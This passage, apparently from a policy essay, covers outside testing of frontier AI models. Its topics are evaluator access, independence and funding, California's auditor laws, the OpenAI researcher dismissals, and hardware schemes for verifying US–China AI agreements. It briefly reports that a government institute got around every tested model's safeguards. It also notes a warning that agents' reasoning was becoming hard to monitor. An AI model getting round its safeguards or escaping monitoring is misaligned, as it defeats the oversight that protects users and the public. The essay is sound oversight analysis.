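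Even so, in the first half of 2026 the institute had better access than the Commission. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the British institute was the only public body that had been able to directly test Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed cybersecurity officials. After four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, the Commission still couldn't say whether it would get access. OpenAI offered the Commission a different model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

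The institute has produced useful findings. In its 2025 account of working with government testers, OpenAI said it had given the institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without some of the usual protections. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the defences against biological misuse, and OpenAI made some changes in response. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a general method of getting around one model's safeguards on biological requests, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Only a tester with repeated access to several companies' models could make that comparison. The institute also took part in the 2024 enclave rehearsal, so it has more experience of secure exchanges than most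 regulators.

The arrangement's weakness is that developers set the terms. The institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no law entitled it to more time. It can't examine a model that a company withholds, and a company that expects a bad result can stop cooperating.

### The British assurance roadmap

Britain has also tried to encourage private checkers. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected growth to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI fall. The figures cover a broad trade that includes companies checking everyday business software. Independent firms account for a fairly small part of it, and very few of them could test a frontier model.

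The roadmap promised work on professional standards and on the information that assessors need from companies, along with an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The fund is smaller than the grants OpenMined alone has received, and because it is a one-off, it doesn't give assessors a steady income, as a common pool paid for by developers might. More importantly, funding assessors doesn't oblige any developer to give them access.

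It is unclear how much of this will survive the change of government. The roadmap is still on the government's website with no notice of withdrawal, but the site now labels it as first published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. The site routinely adds such labels to old policy papers after a change of government, so the label does not show whether the £11 million will still be provided. An assurance firm would be unwise to hire staff in expectation of that money until the new ministers commit to it.

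### Combining the right with the access

The Commission's powers hadn't begun at the time of the Mythos episode, so both it and the British institute had to ask for access. The episode therefore doesn't show that cooperation works better than law. The institute had an established team of testers and couldn't fine anybody, while the Commission was preparing to become Anthropic's regulator. Both differences probably helped the institute, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much each mattered.

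If developers are more open with a tester that can't punish them, Britain should be careful about turning the institute into a regulator. It could keep the institute as it is and give a separate regulator the power to order access when a developer refuses, delays or offers too little time. Most tests would still happen by agreement, but the agreements would be better because developers could no longer refuse access outright. A short law could set this up by naming the models covered, guaranteeing the institute a minimum testing period before release, such as 20 working days, and setting a fine large enough to deter violations.

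The European Commission has strong powers but little practice in using them. Its first demand for model weights could easily come during a hostile case, with the developer's lawyers contesting every technical term and no test environment ready. The Commission would do better to start with a smaller model that fits in an existing enclave, and with a question that isn't urgent. The AI Office would learn whether its experts can do the work and whether an order to switch off logging is enforceable. It could also publish the technical terms of its request for other authorities to copy.

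## Choosing, paying and protecting the checkers

The European Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. In the United States, the developer normally chooses the outside checker, sometimes pays it, and can decline to invite it back. Secure technology doesn't change this, because an enclave correctly computes a score from whatever questions the checker brings. A developer that wants a good score can still look for a checker with easy questions.

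Checkers also have to consider their future access to developers. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wonders what they avoid saying as a result.

The same problem has caused disasters in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, sellers of bonds could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. An accounting firm that loses a client has thousands of other companies to turn to. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models,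 so a checker that loses access to one of them loses a large part of what it could check.

### California's registry and credential

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI. AB 1405 creates a mandatory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 a voluntary credential for auditors that want to be independent verification organizations. Neither law requires developers to be audited, which may partly explain why Anthropic and OpenAI supported them.

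From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. Mondaq explains that an auditor registers by giving the state's Government Operations Agency its certifications, its services, its standard procedure and a list of the laws under which it audits. That is mostly paperwork. The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
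- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

The agency can strike off an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Accenture's wider business with Anthropic could be a problem under the first rule if its subsidiary Faculty ever carried out a covered audit of Anthropic.

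But the law defines a covered audit narrowly, as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework it published under SB 53 would probably count. A secret test of whether a model can help make a weapon might not, because no California law requires the model to pass one. The people who run a secure exchange might therefore never have to register.

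SB 813 requires more of auditors. Applicants must show that they can assess AI risks and choose suitable measures of them. Credentialed organizations must report every year on their methods, changes in their governance and any funding that bears on their independence. The law also directs the agency to avoid duplicate work by accepting earlier audits done to substantially similar requirements. An auditor might, for example, reuse parts of a SOC 2 report. Such a report gives little evidence of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, so the agency will have to be strict about what counts as similar.

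The credential's main attraction for developers is its effect on lawsuits. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, the company's audit under SB 813 "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could presumably also hurt a company that had been told of the fault and done nothing about it. A developer that foresaw this might prefer a less thorough auditor. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than people. A credential that was easy to earn and useful in court would have that effect.

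Newsom's executive order of September 18 brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency now has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for the SB 813 credential and the procedures for suspending it. The opening date for the auditor register is unclear, since Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1, 2027. Either way, an unregistered auditor can keep working in California until the end of 2028.

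The developer still hires the auditor under both laws. The expert group that reported to Newsom in November proposed that the state consider assigning verifiers. State assignment would make verifiers more independent of developers than either law does.

### The evaluators' own standard and its critic

Evaluators have also tried to regulate themselves. Transluce, one of OpenAI's November assessors, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Under AEF-1, the company that provides an AI system may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and complete a checklist about them. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to adopt the standard.

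Besides the limits on ownership, business ties and payment, the AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and direct contact with a company's board. The Forum also wants each company to take in several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

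Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's members are independent. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that fund the evaluators, with staff moving among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of the Forum member Guidelight once advised OpenAI on policy and later worked for a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell had the same links to the groups that checked on them. He applies METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

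People involved in the Forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), on December 3, 2026. In it he complains that the 19-page standard does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest, and he lists the gaps he found.

The clearest gap in the checklist concerns jobs. It includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, but none about a job that ended last month, a recent consulting contract or a job offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found from METR's own disclosure that one of the people who worked on its autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The standard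 didn't require METR to disclose the talks, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly ban a developer's competitor from controlling the assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't by itself bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman also criticizes how the standard handles relatives and friends and donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and says it can't deal with evaluators' hopes of future access.

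He is right about the gap on recent and future jobs, and another line on the checklist would easily close it. California's law already covers the previous 12 months, and its general ban on employment interests would probably apply to a pending job offer. The Forum has a partial defence, since it describes AEF-1 in its letter as one example of the terms needed and admits that far more work is necessary.

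His evidence doesn't establish his larger charge, that the evaluations are "clearly captured", because the ties, though real, don't show that anyone softened a finding. METR reported in November that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in its AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A captured evaluator probably wouldn't have volunteered that criticism. The finding is imperfect evidence of METR's independence, though, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly.

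Banning everyone with industry experience would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Disclosure is a reasonable minimum. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard form to accompany an evaluation, covering how the evaluator was chosen and paid and any conflicts of interest. Disclosure isn't enough for a test that could stop a release, and nobody negotiating for a job with the developer should take part in one.

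### How small the checkers are

CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, more than five times what it received in 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers have thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

The $400,000 of computing that METR, a non-profit, used in its six-day investigation at OpenAI would have consumed about 3 percent of its 2024 income. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture together plan to invest at least $400 million a year in embedded evaluation, about 29 times METR's 2024 income. Much of that money will build skills inside Accenture, which also sells Anthropic's products.

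Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that measures how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August. So investors are willing to back this business, but they will expect it to grow, and the easiest way to grow is to win repeat work from companies that like the results.

Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". More money will help, but training people to understand frontier models takes time, and developers usually offer those people the best-paid jobs.

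### Who should pay

A checker can live on fees from developers, donations, public grants or a pool that all developers pay into.

| Source of money | Who chooses the checker | What a harsh report could cost the checker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The developer | Its next contract | Anthropic and Faculty |
| Philanthropy | The donor decides whom to fund; the developer decides whom to admit | Future access, and perhaps a donor's goodwill | METR |
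| Public grant | The government | Future access, unless the law guarantees it | Britain's £11 million assurance fund |
| Pooled levy | An independent fund or a regulator | Very little, if the developer has no veto | Proposals only |

Direct fees from developers are the quickest funding to arrange. Anthropic said it would pay for Faculty's work because of its "importance and urgency", but added that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. A developer could make direct fees safer by paying the whole sum in advance and giving up the right to end the contract early, but the checker would still want to be hired again. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers happy.

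A checker funded by donations doesn't depend on its clients for money. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and computing credits for running their models. But some donors' fortunes come from AI or technology companies, which is the weakness Bak-Coleman identified. A foundation can also lose interest. One online proposal, *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, says that no single funder should be essential to any evaluator and that AI companies shouldn't have seats on its board.

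Public grants work best for tests that a government wants for its own purposes, such as those on weapons. But grants depend on budgets and on who is in office. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals might also prefer not to fund tests that could make those companies look bad.

Pooled funding is the best long-term way to pay the checkers, because every developer would contribute regardless of what the checkers found. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at about $10 million to $50 million per company, close to the average fee that large American companies pay their financial auditors.

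### A levy in numbers

Suppose a law imposes a levy of 0.1 percent on the revenue of the leading developers, which together earn $40 billion a year. The levy raises $40 million a year. A developer with revenue of $25 billion pays $25 million, and one with revenue of $1 billion pays $1 million. If developers passed the whole cost on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would go up by two cents.

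The $40 million is almost three times METR's 2024 income. At the rough prices in the frontier AI auditing proposal, it could pay for ten moderate-assurance audits at $1 million each and four continuous high-assurance audits at $3 million each. The remaining $18 million could be split into perhaps $8 million for computing, $5 million for writing new secret tests and a $5 million reserve to support a checker that lost other work after an unwelcome report. In its letter, the Forum asks for funding mechanisms that give evaluators this kind of confidence, but doesn't design one.

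Revenue is a convenient base for a levy because companies already measure it, but like the revenue test in Illinois, it misses a developer with no customers. A levy on capital spending would miss the computing that many developers rent, because the spending on chips and buildings appears in a cloud company's accounts. Total spending on AI development, including rented computing, would be a better base than either.

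The United States already funds one oversight body this way. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect audit firms, and made listed companies pay for it through a support fee based mainly on their market value. The fee shows that an industry can finance its own oversight without negotiating over each bill. An AI levy that paid for the checks would go further than this fee, which funds the body that inspects the auditors but leaves companies to choose and pay the auditors themselves.

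Whoever distributes the money will have great influence over the field. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and suggest that the Frontier Model Forum get it started. The Forum is the developers' own body, so it could reasonably collect the first contributions but shouldn't choose the checkers. If the levy is compulsory, a public regulator should choose them. In California that could be the Government Operations Agency, which will already know which organizations hold the SB 813 credential.

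The regulator would announce the claim to be checked, invite credentialed organizations to apply, and pick one with the right skills and no recent ties to the developer. The developer could object to a checker over a conflict of interest or a security risk, but not because the checker is known for being strict. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors that work with a single company. A new team needs weeks to learn how a developer's systems work, so rotating every few years is better than rotating every year.

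Developers may cooperate less with checkers assigned to them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. Developers should therefore stay free to hire evaluators they trust for extra work, but not to present that work as a substitute for the assigned check.

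### Testing and publishing without fear

A researcher who tries to get around a model's safeguards may be breaking the developer's terms of use, even if they aim to report the weakness. A safe harbor is a promise, in a contract or a law, not to punish anyone who tests in good faith and follows stated rules. Software security has had such protections for years. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop organised by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence wanted the same for AI.

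Safe harbor rules are necessary because good research can look like an attack. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described getting a model to reveal personal information from its training data and stealing parts of a commercial model, much as a thief would. A reasonable safe harbor would cover researchers who use their own accounts, stop when they reach other people's data, report the fault privately and give the developer time to fix it. It should stop the developer from suing them or closing their accounts. A developer can promise this itself, but only a legislature can protect researchers from prosecution.

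Checkers in a secure exchange need this protection less, because the developer has approved every program they run. They still need it when they come across something outside the agreed test, such as a sign that the developer has misdescribed the model. The contract should let them report such findings to the regulator without asking the developer first.

A right to publish matters more to most checkers, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Between August 12 and October 29, METR examined data on training and computing and results from unreleased models, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions.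 As a result, the public has to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a serious reason, and the Forum's letter would allow it, since it permits redactions to protect intellectual property and public safety.

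METR took no fee and reached its own conclusions, so better funding wouldn't have solved this problem. A second organization, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could have solved it by reading the deleted evidence and stating whether it supported METR's conclusions. The public would then have had more than one group's word, and Anthropic would have kept its secrets.

Checkers also need protection after they publish. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024), Deb Raji, an experienced AI auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face. The Forum wants safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate. Developers are more likely to retaliate by cutting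 off access than by suing, and retaliation of that kind is much harder to prove. A developer that drops a checker within a year of a critical report should at least have to give the regulator its reasons in writing.

### What checkers owe in return

A developer that opens its systems is entitled to expect the checker to keep its secrets. The contract should limit who sees them, forbid using them for anything but the check, and require the checker to report a suspected leak within a day or two. A checker that leaks secrets recklessly or deliberately should lose its credential, because a small non-profit could never pay the damages for stolen weights. A person who has seen a developer's methods shouldn't go straight to work on the same subject for a rival.

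California requires registered auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. For an audit of a safety framework, those files might describe weaknesses in a company's defences, and a small auditing firm would have to protect them all that time. A secure exchange produces much safer records. The enclave's contents are erased when it shuts down, but the checker can keep the approved code, the attestation and the result. The agency should confirm that these count as supporting documents. Otherwise a cautious auditor might feel obliged to copy material that the exchange was meant to keep from it.

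People who handle model weights or dangerous questions also need security vetting. A developer that does the vetting itself can use it to exclude critics. To address this, Britain required government clearance at the Huawei centre. This would also suit the most sensitive AI checks, but clearances take time, and foreign experts may not qualify. Most staff wouldn't need clearance in a secure exchange, because they would see only the questions and the result.

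### The dismissals at OpenAI

Checkers learn a great deal from employees, who need to know what they are allowed to share. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

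Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he called the stated reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing. Wang wrote that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

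OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It says its investigation confirmed that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also says that there was a significant breach of trust and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sides largely with the researchers and notes that OpenAI didn't say whether it had told them about this further misconduct. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators.

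Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, since Korbak could have believed that his job allowed him to share something that OpenAI thought its policies forbade. OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing details about former employees, but its silence leaves the remaining staff unsure what they are allowed to share. Balesni said some colleagues feared that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders.

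The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI's November agreement with METR shows that the company didn't cut METR off.

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, so they may not cover an engineer who explains training records to an invited evaluator. A law on outside checks should protect any employee who answers a checker's questions truthfully within the agreed scope. An employer that dismisses someone over contact with a checker should have to give written reasons, and a neutral reviewer should be able to read the evidence in confidence.

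A simpler step developers can take now is to give employees and checkers a shared channel that records what each side sends. The company could then trace a real leak, and an employee accused of sharing too much could point to the record. The Forum's letter is right to ask for candid one-on-one conversations, and these should happen outside the channel because few people are candid when they know their employer can read every word. Employees need a written list of the subjects they may discuss in those conversations, and the checker should have a copy.

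## Verification between rival states

A court or regulator can punish a developer that cheats an auditor, but nobody has that power over the United States or China. Suppose the two governments agreed that no new model could go into wide use until it had passed a secret test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. Each would want to check the other and would assume that the other's inspectors included spies.

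Commercial enclaves weren't designed to resist a great power, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every state-level attacker. Each government would also distrust attestations signed by the other country's chips.

Inspecting chips can't rule out sabotage, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a component or changing the layout, and even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple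 chips.

In Google's pilots, everyone knew which model was in the enclave, but a state under a treaty also has to show that it isn't running anything forbidden elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires inspectors to confirm both that a state's declared uses of large-scale computing are genuine and permitted, and that it has no undeclared ones. An enclave can help only with checking the declared uses.

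### The Oxford proposal

In a 2025 Oxford report, Harack and colleagues propose recording what a data center does and checking the records later, somewhere else. The records are cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from a file, much like the fingerprints that identify the software in an enclave. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and changing one character of the file produces a different string. A country that hands over the string today can reveal the file next year and prove that it is the same file.

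If country B is checking country A, the process works roughly as follows.

1. Engineers from both countries inspect one of A's data centers. They confirm what hardware it contains, install sensors that would reveal tampering, and bring every route for data in or out under control.
2. A trains or runs its models. Devices in the data center compute commitments to the code, inputs and outputs and send them to B, while A keeps the data itself.
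3. When a check is due, A sends encrypted copies of the relevant data to a neutral data center, and B sends its secret tests there.
4. The neutral data center recomputes the commitments. If they match the strings B already has, A has supplied the true records.
5. Enclaves in the neutral data center run B's tests on the records, using code that both countries have reviewed.
6. Both countries receive the result, and the center erases the data.

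In the biological weapons example, B would learn whether the model that A used had passed the test. B wouldn't see the model's weights, and A wouldn't see B's questions.

The commitments could come from the AI chips, since the leading ones already support confidential computing, or from devices attached to the network. The devices don't need the most advanced semiconductors, so the two countries could build them together or take samples apart. They would record the traffic between groups of dozens or hundreds of chips, because the traffic within each group is probably too heavy to record. Using both methods would force a cheater to defeat two unrelated systems at once.

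In a stricter version, devices would lock A's finished model with one key from each country, so A couldn't use it until B had completed the check and released its key. A would have a strong reason to cooperate, because large models are expensive to train and A couldn't use this one otherwise. But B could delay A's best model by inventing doubts about it, and few governments would accept that risk.

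| | Country A (inspected) | Country B (inspecting) |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | The result, and the code that runs the tests | The result, and what hardware the data center contains |
| Does not learn | B's secret test material | A's weights, training data and private code |
| Must still trust | That the devices and the neutral center don't leak, and that B's hidden material does only what B claims | That the commitments cover everything the chips did, that the tests would catch a violation, and that A has no hidden data centers |

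The most ambitious part is the neutral data center, which both countries would guard, preferably in a third country not closely aligned with either. Nothing would enter or leave without both countries' consent. The host country could still seize the building, so each side might insist on being able to wipe or destroy the computers' memory. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but they admit that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. They call the center's feasibility a major crux for the whole field.

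Software can't settle every question, so human assessors might sometimes have to examine the records inside the center. They could report only a yes or no to both countries, but they would still remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for any government or leading AI company for several years. For the most sensitive cases, they also consider having assessors live in isolation for years, though they doubt this would usually be workable.

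The proposal also covers only computing in data centers. A model that uses the internet as it works could send or receive data in ways that are hard to verify. Harack and colleagues expect that even five years of serious effort would make only limited verification possible for AI in weapons.

### What is ready and what is missing

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to catch a violation, which they call layers. Once fully built, each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself.

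| Layer | How it would work | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against states |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips after more research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Checkers rerun samples of the declared work and see if the total matches the power used | Could be added to existing chips after more research |
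| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Simple to start; success depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Possible without the other state's consent, but hard for third parties to confirm |

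The layers that depend on people are the most readily available, and they cover a weakness of the technical ones. Even a perfect network tap can't help inspectors find a data center they don't know exists, but an engineer who works there might report it. Whistleblowers are likely to be rarest, however, in the countries that punish them most harshly. A treaty with such a country would depend more on the technical layers, which Baker and colleagues think a state could probably evade until substantial further research is done.

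*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier review from Cankaya's institute, relies more on inspectors. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace the missing technology. For example, engineers might one day build chips that securely report their own location. Until then, inspectors can visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no chips leave.

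Inspectors can also limit what the chips can do. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions in text. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving each group of, for example, 128 chips fast internal connections but only a slow connection to everything else. The groups could then serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the connections by examining the hardware, without reading any code.

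Inspectors would find it much harder to establish how a country has used all its chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a data center runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which gives 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. But 25 such data centers would together have 5 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for that run. This is why Scher and Thiergart worry about advances in training one model across many sites. Inspectors would have to cover fairly small data centers and leave very little chip time unexplained.

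Inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to confirm the accounts, but they would need computers that both countries trusted with the data. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". Inspectors also can't count chips that a country hides. The best remedy is to track chips from the factory, which is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

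Published estimates of how long the technology would take to develop vary widely, partly because they cover different things. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test a tamper-resistant processor for monitoring existing AI chips in less than two years. IFP's plan for a similar device allows three years for a prototype. In 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated that a crash program could make a few important data centers verifiable in about one year, and that wider and more robust coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. Simple monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months.

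The experts the UN board consulted disagreed about whether hardware could ever be used for verification between states. The optimists expected production at scale to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it a "total impossibility". Given this disagreement, a government would be unwise to sign a treaty that depended on the hardware being ready by a particular date.

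### A design without mutually trusted chips

Cankaya has since proposed a method that needs neither the neutral data center nor a chip that both countries trust. Network taps in A's data center would send B commitments, much as in the Oxford proposal, but A's data would never leave the site. Checks would run on three small groups of computers inside A's facility, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. All three would run the same check on the same data, and no result would leave the site unless all three results matched.

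The two countries would need to trust only simple parts that each could inspect with a microscope, such as glass fibers that split a beam of light so that both sides receive the same signal. B's devices couldn't secretly add information to their messages, because A would see every message and recompute it.

B would check a random sample of A's records. If one record in 1,000 showed a violation and B sampled 3,000, it would have about a 95 percent chance of catching A (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰), provided it recognised a violation when it saw one. Cankaya argues that a state will be deterred if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, is greater than what it expects to gain by cheating.

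Honest mistakes complicate this. If a hardware fault made one record in 10,000 look suspicious and B sampled 3,000 a day, an innocent country would face about two false alarms a week. Treating each one as a treaty violation would soon destroy the agreement, while ignoring them would let cheats pass off violations as faults. Cankaya wants the two countries to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice, but he leaves the details open.

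Keeping the data on A's territory should make this design easier for a secretive government to accept than the Oxford one, but it also leaves B's equipment in A's possession if the agreement collapses. The design is still a draft, which Cankaya published partly so experts could point out his mistakes.

Engineers have begun testing parts of a verification system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running a separate testbed, where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement is better than that of Google's pilots, whose technical report described no outside attack. But testing a rack in a friendly laboratory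 is much easier than verifying a data center in a rival country.

### From research to an agreement

Governments can fund research before they agree on anything else. According to Amodo's summary of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. Amodo, which builds verification technology and would benefit from the funding, counts that technology among those tools. The request is still significant because these developers would be subject to the monitoring.

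Funding should cover attempts to break verification systems as well as the development of new ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency, fund the work. Harack and colleagues recommend publishing the designs and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw, since even two great powers working together might miss something. They also recommend building AI data centers away from weapons sites. This costs little if it is done at the planning stage, but a country that doesn't do it may later have to choose between refusing inspectors and moving its chips.

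The next step would be a joint pilot to verify a claim that exposes neither side's secrets. The two governments could put a rack of chips in a third country and load it with a public model. One team would run either that model or a slightly altered version, and the other would have to tell which from the commitments and a few samples. The engineers could learn from a wrong answer what to fix. As a precedent, American and Soviet technical teams jointly developed and tested nuclear verification equipment during the Cold War.

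The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would be a natural place to plan such a pilot, but it doesn't oblige either government to fund one or admit the other's inspectors.

If pilots succeeded, the governments would have to agree on which country hosts the facility, who guards it, and what happens to the equipment if one side withdraws. Britain and Huawei both had to approve the premises of their evaluation centre, and rival states would probably both insist on approving theirs. The governments would also have to agree on inspectors. Cankaya suggests that one state could require inspection teams to include people of diverse backgrounds who watch one another, which would make it harder for the other to recruit a whole team as spies.

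The agreement could start small. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared purpose, because the institution that spent the money would report to all of them. A later accord might cover a few named data centers and a single rule, such as testing models before wide use. The countries could then move more of their chips into neutral data centers in equal steps. Each step would make withdrawal more expensive, because a country that left could lose the chips it had placed there. A full treaty would have to wait until inspectors could also search convincingly for undeclared computing.

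### Why states might refuse anyway

Governments may reject all this technology even if it works. They increasingly regard frontier AI as a matter of national security, and the UN board expects some to see verification as a threat to their systems or an intrusion into domestic affairs. Disclosing even the location of a data center can help an enemy plan an attack. A government that thinks it is ahead may also choose to keep its lead rather than prove that it has stopped.

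Cankaya's condition for deterrence shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a government values a secret lead in AI at 100 and puts the harm from being exposed at 20. It would cheat even if it were certain to be caught, because the lead is worth more to it than the harm. Better sensors can make detection more likely, but they can't make the punishment harsher. They can reduce the value of cheating by catching it before the lead is worth much, but only if other countries are prepared to respond.

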